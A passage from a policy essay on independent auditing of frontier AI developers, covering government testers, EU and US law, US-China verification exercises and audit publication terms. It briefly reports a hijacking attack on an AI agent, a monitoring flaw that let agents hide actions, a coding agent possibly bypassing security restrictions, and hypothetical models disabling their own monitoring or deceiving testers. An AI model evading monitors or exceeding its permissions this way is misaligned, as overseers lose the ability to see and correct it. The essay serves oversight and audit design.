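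Auditors need legal protection too, because attacking a model or its monitoring system can breach a company's terms of use or a computer crime law. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for good-faith auditing that apply only to auditors who follow established best practice. They also warn against a liability gap, in which nobody has to pay for harm that a careless auditor missed.

Under the main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A single lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt any non-profit in this field, which is an argument for protecting verifiers. But a cap on damages would address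 that risk and still give them a reason to be careful.

### What government testers do now

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), regularly test frontier models. They work under voluntary agreements, so each developer decides what to show them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of this work, though from the company's side. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. Its testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It let them control the computers the agent could reach in that session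 and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team with less time might have stopped after concluding that the flaws were useless.

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the AI systems that monitor users. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

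This is deep access to one set of safeguards, and in some ways better access than OpenAI's embedded assessors have in 2026. But it falls far short of an audit of the company, because in neither project did the government's testers check whether OpenAI reviews its training runs, who can copy its weights, or whether managers overrule safety staff. A weekly exchange of attacks and repairs also makes the testers partly responsible for the safeguards, so they could no longer audit those safeguards fully independently.

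An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed US agencies to set up a framework under which developers can offer the government a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The framework is also voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, as MeriTalk reports. The bill would make access mandatory, but only for models about to be released, so it wouldn't cover most of what happens inside the company.

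CAISI would need many more people to go further. Lawmakers have proposed giving it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). At $5 million each, twenty AAL-3 audits a year would use all of it, and CAISI also has to write standards and test models.

### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information (Article 91). It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code (Article 92). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

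The Commission can impose these fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. The word "incomplete" is important to an auditor looking for omissions, because it makes leaving a training run off a requested list an offence in itself. But neither article mentions interviewing staff or inspecting a data centre, so the Commission would have to find the omission in documents the company supplied or hear of it from an informant.

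The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, covers outside evaluators more directly. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who examine a released model in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. The exception for a shortage of evaluators is understandable in a field this small, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

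In the United States, the Illinois law SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Two California bills from 2025, as introduced, dealt mainly with who may audit. SB 813 offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body approved by the state had certified their models. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting misconduct, but being on the register would not by itself give an auditor access to a company.

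The White House accord of 29 September has even less legal force. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Auditors therefore can't use it to demand documents or require publication of their findings.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would change much of this. It would apply in tiers to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge continually whether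 the framework is good enough.

| | Who examines | What they may see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (in force) | Commission staff, or experts the Commission appoints | Documents on request; the model, possibly including source code | Nothing automatically |
| **EU Code of Practice** (voluntary) | Outside evaluators whom the developer engages | The model | A summary of the developer's report, where this helps to assess or reduce risk |
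| **FRONTIER Act, annual audit** (bill) | A third party with no financial interest in the developer | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| **FRONTIER Act, continuing verification** (bill) | A licensed verifier whom the developer hires | The same, including evidence about internal use of models | The same, at least every six months |

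The bill would give a verifier far better terms than any assessor obtained in 2026. The company could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the verifier would have to describe every material limit on its access. The government would receive each report when the company did. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the verifier would have to say so within seven days, a rule much like auditors' proposal for certificates that lapse.

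Neither the EU rules nor the bill sets an assurance level. Under the bill, a verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but could do so after a month of reading or after three years of monitoring. The lead partner must certify that the report omits nothing material. She could do so honestly and still have missed a training run, since the company has to give access to its records only "upon request". The bill requires the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for assessments, and to do so within 180 days, so officials could close this gap by requiring every report to state its assurance level and trust assumptions.

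The penalties may also be too small. The maximum is $1 million per violation per day. Suppose a verifier asks for a list of all training runs, and the company leaves one off for 90 days. If the company thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most $18 million. Renting enough chips to train a model like GPT-4 in that time would cost about $28 million, so a company that can pay for the hidden run could also pay the expected fine.

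*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. In late November, according to Vedomosti, he still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but President Trump will still be able to veto their bills. OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

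Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that the bill requiring these audits would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning audits, transparency or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The summary names Illinois's SB 315 as a target. If Congress passed the bill this month, companies would have until December 2027 to hire their first federal auditors, shortly before the Illinois audits are due to begin. A weaker federal law that still blocked new state rules could result in fewer audits than the states had already required.

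### Government examiners or private auditors?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the best case for a government examiner. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* distinguishes between checking whether a company follows its safety framework and deciding whether the framework is adequate. A private firm can do the checking, but somebody who answers to the public should make the political judgement about how much risk the public should bear. ARI also argues that there is no healthy market of verifiers yet. It wants a standing team of federal examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, with private verifiers joining later if enough good ones appear.

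Supporters of private auditors argue that officials can't keep up with AI. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), which has long promoted this model, says competing verifiers would improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved poor. Brundage and colleagues add that with private auditors, the public doesn't have to rely entirely on one government's expertise and agility. Independent auditors are also useful if a government wants its companies to win a race. Government examiners would report to officials under Trump, who, according to the Associated Press, has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry.

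Competition could easily reward leniency, though. Under the bill, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to act. But if a lenient verifier faces a 1% chance of such a failure each year, it can expect to keep its licence for decades. The threat of revocation is then too remote to outweigh the risk of losing a client next month for being strict.

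The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that more frequent checks would help. The bill lets the Commerce Department order a new assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. Officials should use this power on randomly chosen reports, not just after an accident. In the last phase of ARI's plan, two verifiers examine each kind of risk at each company. The company picks one and the government assigns the other, so a lenient report is likely to stand out.

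Government examiners miss things too, as they did at JPMorgan Chase, and ARI concedes that the government probably couldn't examine every developer continuously. The two models fit together well for a first trial. Private auditors could do most of the work, with one or two cleared officials on the team. An agency would receive the company's attestations and the unredacted report, then repeat a small part of the audit. The government should still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

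### Why rival states need more

If two rival governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would need AAL-4 audits, because either government could undermine the trust assumptions behind even an AAL-3 audit. It could pressure every auditor in its territory, order engineers to keep quiet, and help its companies tamper with the monitors. It might also jail whistleblowers as spies, and the other side has no court that can fine it.

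Some AAL-4 tools work less well between states. Hardware attestation is convincing only to people who trust the chipmaker. Chinese inspectors would have good reason to suspect that an American agency had persuaded an American chipmaker to build in a way to forge signatures, and Americans would suspect the same of Chinese chipmakers.

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent that relies less on trust in the other side's equipment. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors picked a missile, the hosts covered its warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. They learned how many warheads the missile carried, but not how the warheads were designed. AI inspectors could count chips and measure how heavily the developer uses them without seeing the AI model.

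The comparison has limits. An engineer can start a training job in seconds, much faster than anyone can add a warhead to a missile, so visits would have to be backed by permanent monitoring. Warhead inspectors also visited only declared bases. Satellites and spies searched for hidden ones, but they would probably overlook a small data centre in an ordinary warehouse. Inspections also depend on politics. Those under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

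### A first exercise for the United States and China

Rivals can test verification methods before they agree to binding limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty capping the size of underground nuclear tests, but neither ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests on site, and both ratified the treaty two years later. The measurements were only one reason, but they let both sides check the methods they had been arguing about.

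A joint AI exercise could be much less sensitive. When Britain and Norway practised inspecting the dismantling of a warhead in 2009, they used a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt, and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear power. Americans and Chinese could likewise practise in a third country with a few hundred older chips that both may lawfully buy, an openly available model and public data, without revealing any of their own models, data centres or customers.

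One team would host, running the machines and declaring its jobs, while the other team inspected, and then they would swap roles. In each of 40 sessions, a sealed coin toss would decide whether the hosts also ran an undeclared training job. Inspectors who guessed would get 30 or more sessions right in about one of every 900 such 40-session trials, so a score of 30 would show that their method works better than guessing. The teams should count missed jobs and false accusations separately, because a false accusation between nuclear powers could be as dangerous as a missed violation.

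The exercise could also test whether rivals can trust the same meter. The builders supply two meters for each one needed. The other side picks one at random to install and takes the second apart. If the builders tamper with one meter in each of ten pairs, and dismantling always exposes tampering, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected. If they tamper with one meter in only one pair, that chance is 1 in 2, so the system shouldn't depend on any single meter.

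Both teams would have a reason to hold back their best methods. A host who uses her best way of hiding a training job teaches the other side to look for it, and an inspector who uses her best detector shows the other side what to evade. Each country would probably hold back, so a good score would probably overstate how well inspectors could detect real cheating, as would a good score on planted discrepancies.

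## Publishing access, assumptions and obstacles

Government inspectors can report to their own government in secret, but most people who rely on an audit of an AI company will see only what the auditors publish. They therefore have to judge the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

Suppose two audit teams report, in the same words, that they found no sign of a developer's models tampering with their monitoring. Both teams asked for the same ten sets of records, but the first received nine and the second four. If tampering would have left evidence in just one set, equally likely to be any of the ten, and the auditors would have recognised it, the first team had a 90% chance of finding it and the second had a 40% chance. A reader who began with a 20% suspicion of tampering should lower it to about 2% after reading the first team's report, but only to 13% after reading the second's.

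Even 13% is generous, because it assumes the company picked the six refusals at random. If managers knew which set held the evidence, they would have refused that one, and readers could learn nothing from the clean result.

Readers rarely learn what access auditors had, what they assumed or what obstacles they met. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that contracts between developers and outside assessors were seldom public. According to Infobae, outside experts told TechCrunch that Apollo's access at OpenAI was too narrow for a credible judgement, but readers can't check this without knowing what OpenAI refused.

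Apollo Research published its starting position in September. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's, partly because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted access limited to agreed claims, models and periods. Readers can compare the two positions, but they can't see what Apollo asked for in between or why OpenAI refused.

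### A public record of the trial

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and any recommendations. Auditors should also publish a short record of how the audit went. They could open it on the day they sign the contract and update it until the last dispute is over.

The table shows such a record for Transluce's six-week assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests. The entries come from Transluce's announcement of 13 November, and "blank" marks information it doesn't contain.

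| Field | What auditors should write | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | A statement that could turn out to be false | How well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in scoring); standard for "well": blank |
| **Period** | Dates of the work, and of the systems and records examined | Six weeks from early December; dates of the records: blank |
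| **Systems covered** | Every model version and tool, and known omissions | "A handful" of models, at least one internal-only; names and versions: blank |
| **Access requested** | Every request, including those made before signing | Blank |
| **Access granted** | What the auditors could open and what they could do with it | Raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents; use of some of Transluce's own tools and tests |
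| **Delays** | Days between each request and the answer | Blank |
| **Methods** | Procedures, sample sizes, and who chose the samples | Review of OpenAI's tests, with some independent testing; sample sizes and selection: blank |
| **Trust assumptions** | What the auditors didn't check, and what follows if it is false | Blank |
| **Redactions** | Number, length, category and effect | None yet; OpenAI may request them |
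| **Disagreements** | Both sides' accounts, and who decided | None reported; disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee |
| **Cost** | Fees, computing, and staff time on both sides | No fee; OpenAI covers computing; amounts and staff time: blank |
| **Voiding event** | A change after which readers should stop relying on the finding | Blank |

Four of the twelve fields are blank, and five more have gaps. Transluce wrote the announcement before starting work, so it couldn't have listed delays or sample sizes. It has told the public more than most assessors do, and its final report should fill many of the gaps. But auditors can write down the claim and the event that would void it before they see any evidence. For example, Transluce could have said that its conclusion would lapse if OpenAI rewrote the tests, or if a new model recognised them as tests much more often than the models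 Transluce examined.

If Transluce's promise to publish its requests covers only the six-week trial, readers won't see what OpenAI refused in the negotiations before signing, when the two sides set most of the limits.

Auditors also need to state the dates their findings cover and the date they publish them. In their summer review, METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. They published their summary on 22 October, according to Reuters, so its description of the system was at least three months old.

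The record should list delays because access can come too late to be useful. If a document arrives in the fifth week of a six-week trial, the company can truthfully say that it granted the request, even if the auditors had no time to follow up on what they read.

### Saying what happens if an assumption is false

For each trust assumption, auditors should say exactly what they assumed, why they didn't check it, and what would happen to their conclusion if the assumption were false. "We assumed that the company gave us accurate information" is too general to be useful, because it would be true of almost any audit.

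For example, an auditor reads 3,000 transcripts from an archive of 300,000 and finds no deception. If the company drew the transcripts at random, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of the archive contains deception she would recognise, or at most about 300 transcripts. If the company picked them in some other way, she knows nothing about the other 297,000. She could write:

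> We could not see the full archive, so we assumed the company drew the transcripts at random. If it did not, our finding applies only to the 3,000 transcripts we read.

Some false assumptions damage an audit's conclusions more than others. If the tested model wasn't the one customers use, any conclusion about customers' safety is unsupported. If one of twelve versions of the model saved during training was missing, the findings on the other eleven still stand, but the auditors can't say that a behaviour never appeared during training. If the company misreported its staff hours, only the cost estimate changes. Auditors should put the most damaging assumption at the top of their list of assumptions so that readers don't have to look for it among routine ones.

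Auditors should also say which assumptions must all be true for a conclusion to hold. If a conclusion needs five independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to be true, there is only a 59% chance that all five are. The auditors may not be able to defend precise probabilities, but even a rough estimate would show readers that a conclusion can be weak even when each assumption behind it is reasonable.

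Findings against the company also depend on assumptions. Auditors who count 12 attempts to disable a monitor may be assuming that none were exercises by the company's security team. If four were exercises, the correct count is eight. Stating the assumption gives the company a fair chance to correct the number.

### What the companies may remove

The publication terms of the 2026 trials differ a great deal. To compare them, suppose assessors in each trial discover that an unreleased model switched off its own monitoring in 12 internal sessions, and an engineer tells them that her managers had known for a month.

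The terms for METR's work at Anthropic come from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The terms for Apollo come from its own statement, which thezvi quotes. The last column shows how each set of terms would apply to the imagined finding.

| Trial | What the company may remove | What the assessors may say about it | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer** | Sensitive information, from what was already only a broad summary | They can't disclose redactions independently | Probably that a model evaded monitoring, but not whether OpenAI had removed something worse |
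| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | That a model evaded monitoring, perhaps without the evidence; the engineer's account only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce also can't publish any results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | Nothing specific about this model |
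| **METR at Anthropic** | Passages in narrow categories fixed in advance; no veto | That the cuts are excessive, without revealing what they contained | That a model evaded monitoring, with any evidence outside those categories |

The summer review is the only one of these with a real public result. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary. The summary included a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. It also described a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. So negative findings can remain after heavy cuts, but readers can't tell whether these were the worst flaws the assessors found or just the worst ones OpenAI was willing to publish. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

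Apollo's terms are better because it can describe the effect of a redaction. OpenAI also promises not to redact a finding simply for being unfavourable. Apollo can check this more easily than OpenAI's similar promise about withholding data, because it will have read every passage OpenAI asks it to remove but can't judge a document it has never seen. In each of its two reports, Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

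The word "simply" weakens that promise, because evidence that training went wrong nearly always reveals something about how the company trains. OpenAI will therefore often have a legitimate reason to remove a passage that also embarrasses it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that limits on the published evidence could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. The contract could address this by letting the company redact evidence but never the conclusion, its severity or the number of incidents.

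Anthropic's terms are the strongest of the four, because the company had to choose the categories of material it could cut before anyone knew what METR would find. The terms work only if those categories stay narrow. A category as broad as "training methods" would cover the evidence for almost any finding about alignment. METR's right to call the cuts excessive would also be more useful if METR named the conclusion the cuts weakened. The embedded team's colleagues at METR can't help much with that judgement, because even those who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work.

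### Facts learned from staff

An employee's account may be mistaken or unfair, so it is reasonable to require confirmation before anyone publishes it as fact.

But when assessors ask OpenAI to attest to something an engineer told them, OpenAI learns that somebody talked. If only three approved contacts worked on the training run, it will suspect those three. After the dismissals of the three safety researchers, that risk may keep staff silent. Assessors can protect a source by looking for a document that proves the same fact. If there isn't one, they can submit 20 statements for attestation at once, mixing those from staff with those from files.

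OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally. The value of a statement depends on its wording. "We are not aware of any such incident" can be true because nobody looked. "On 12 January, our head of security searched all monitoring records from June to December and found no such incident" specifies who searched, when and which records, so others can later show that it is false if it is.

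When Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to attest to a fact, it should say which of its four claims the fact concerned and whether it would have strengthened or weakened that claim. A count of refusals alone would mean little, since the missing facts might be trivial.

### When silence means nothing

Transluce's restriction on internal-only models hides bad news most effectively. Its public report will omit results on these models whether they behave perfectly or regularly deceive their testers, so readers can't infer anything from the omission. These are also the models that nobody outside the company can test.

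Transluce is allowed to say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If it says so regardless of what the hidden results were, readers learn nothing about them. But if it says so only when the results were bad, readers can infer that they were bad, and OpenAI could argue that this breaks the agreement. The two sides should agree on when Transluce can make this statement before it has any results.

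OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. It could then state publicly, in one sentence, whether the unpublished results would make the public conclusion worse. This would reveal nothing about the model's design, and committee members would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't known about those results.

Developers and auditors can also test their redaction rules before relying on them. The auditors write 20 mock reports and decide at random which ones contain a serious problem. The company redacts them all under the proposed rules, and independent readers then judge which reports contained a problem. A reader guessing at random would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. If readers do no better than chance, the rules hide serious problems even when the company applies them honestly.

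### How long the company may take

A right to publish is worth much less if the company can use its right to review to delay publication. OpenAI will see Transluce's report before release, but Transluce's announcement contains no deadline for requesting redactions. Infobae found no date for Apollo's final report either. The summary of the summer review came out 72 days after the work ended. That delay might be reasonable for a security flaw that takes weeks to fix, but it is long for a finding about a model the company may soon replace.

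Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured way to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A contract could give the company 15 working days to submit corrections and request redactions. The auditors would then publish the report with any disputed passages blacked out until someone settles the dispute, so that a disagreement over one paragraph couldn't delay the whole report.

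### Would publication help attackers?

A detailed account of how an AI agent escaped monitoring could help someone attack the same system. It could also end up in the training data of later models. These are good reasons to withhold the method for a time, but not to hide that the monitoring failed.

Software companies have dealt with this problem for decades. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says that when OpenAI finds flaws in other people's software, it will first report them privately and usually publish only with the other company's consent. But OpenAI reserves the right to inform others, including the public, without that consent in certain circumstances. METR and Redwood had no comparable right to reveal what OpenAI redacted from their summary. Auditors could reasonably ask OpenAI to accept the same terms when they audit it.

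Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since 2025, it has also announced each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor, naming the product but not explaining how to exploit the flaw.

Auditors could release their findings in similar stages. Within a week of confirming a serious flaw, they would publicly disclose that it exists and how severe it is. At the same time, they would give the full account to the company's board and a regulator. They would publish a technical description once they had checked the repair, or after 90 days if the company hadn't fixed the flaw. If publishing the details would still be dangerous then, the regulator could extend the delay, but the public record should show the extension and its new end date.

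Boards and regulators each have a weakness as recipients of the full report. OpenAI's board committee can act within days, but it belongs to the organisation under audit. A government agency is more independent, but no general US law requires a developer to send it such a report, so the audit contract would have to require it. Companies may worry that a journalist could then obtain the report through a freedom of information request. US law exempts trade secrets from these requests, and the company can mark those passages when it submits the report.

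A list of refused access requests is less useful to an attacker than a description of a flaw, though it could point to systems that no outsider has checked. For security records, auditors can publish only the category and the number of refusals, and tell the regulator which files were withheld.

### Would publication deter volunteers?

OpenAI invited four assessors, and critics then used the published terms against it. Mother Jones, for example, objected that OpenAI had left METR's "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" undefined. Critics would have had no terms to quote if OpenAI had invited nobody, so managers elsewhere could conclude that it is safer to host no trial or to demand that the terms stay secret.

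Nobody has measured how strong this effect is. Anthropic accepted more demanding terms from METR than OpenAI accepted from Apollo, so at least one developer will volunteer for an audit without having a veto. But Anthropic promotes itself as a careful company and may gain more than its rivals from looking open. A developer with a worse record might refuse the same terms, though it probably needs an audit most.

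Auditors can make openness less damaging to a company while still requiring it. They can use the same record for every developer, and anyone comparing the companies can include those that have hosted no trial, with every field blank. OpenAI's partial access would then look better than no access. Auditors can also separate refusals that leave a claim unsupported from those that make little difference, so a company doesn't get the same headline for protecting a customer's name as for hiding a failed test. The company should have space beside each refusal to give its reason in its own words, and the auditors should say whether they accept it.
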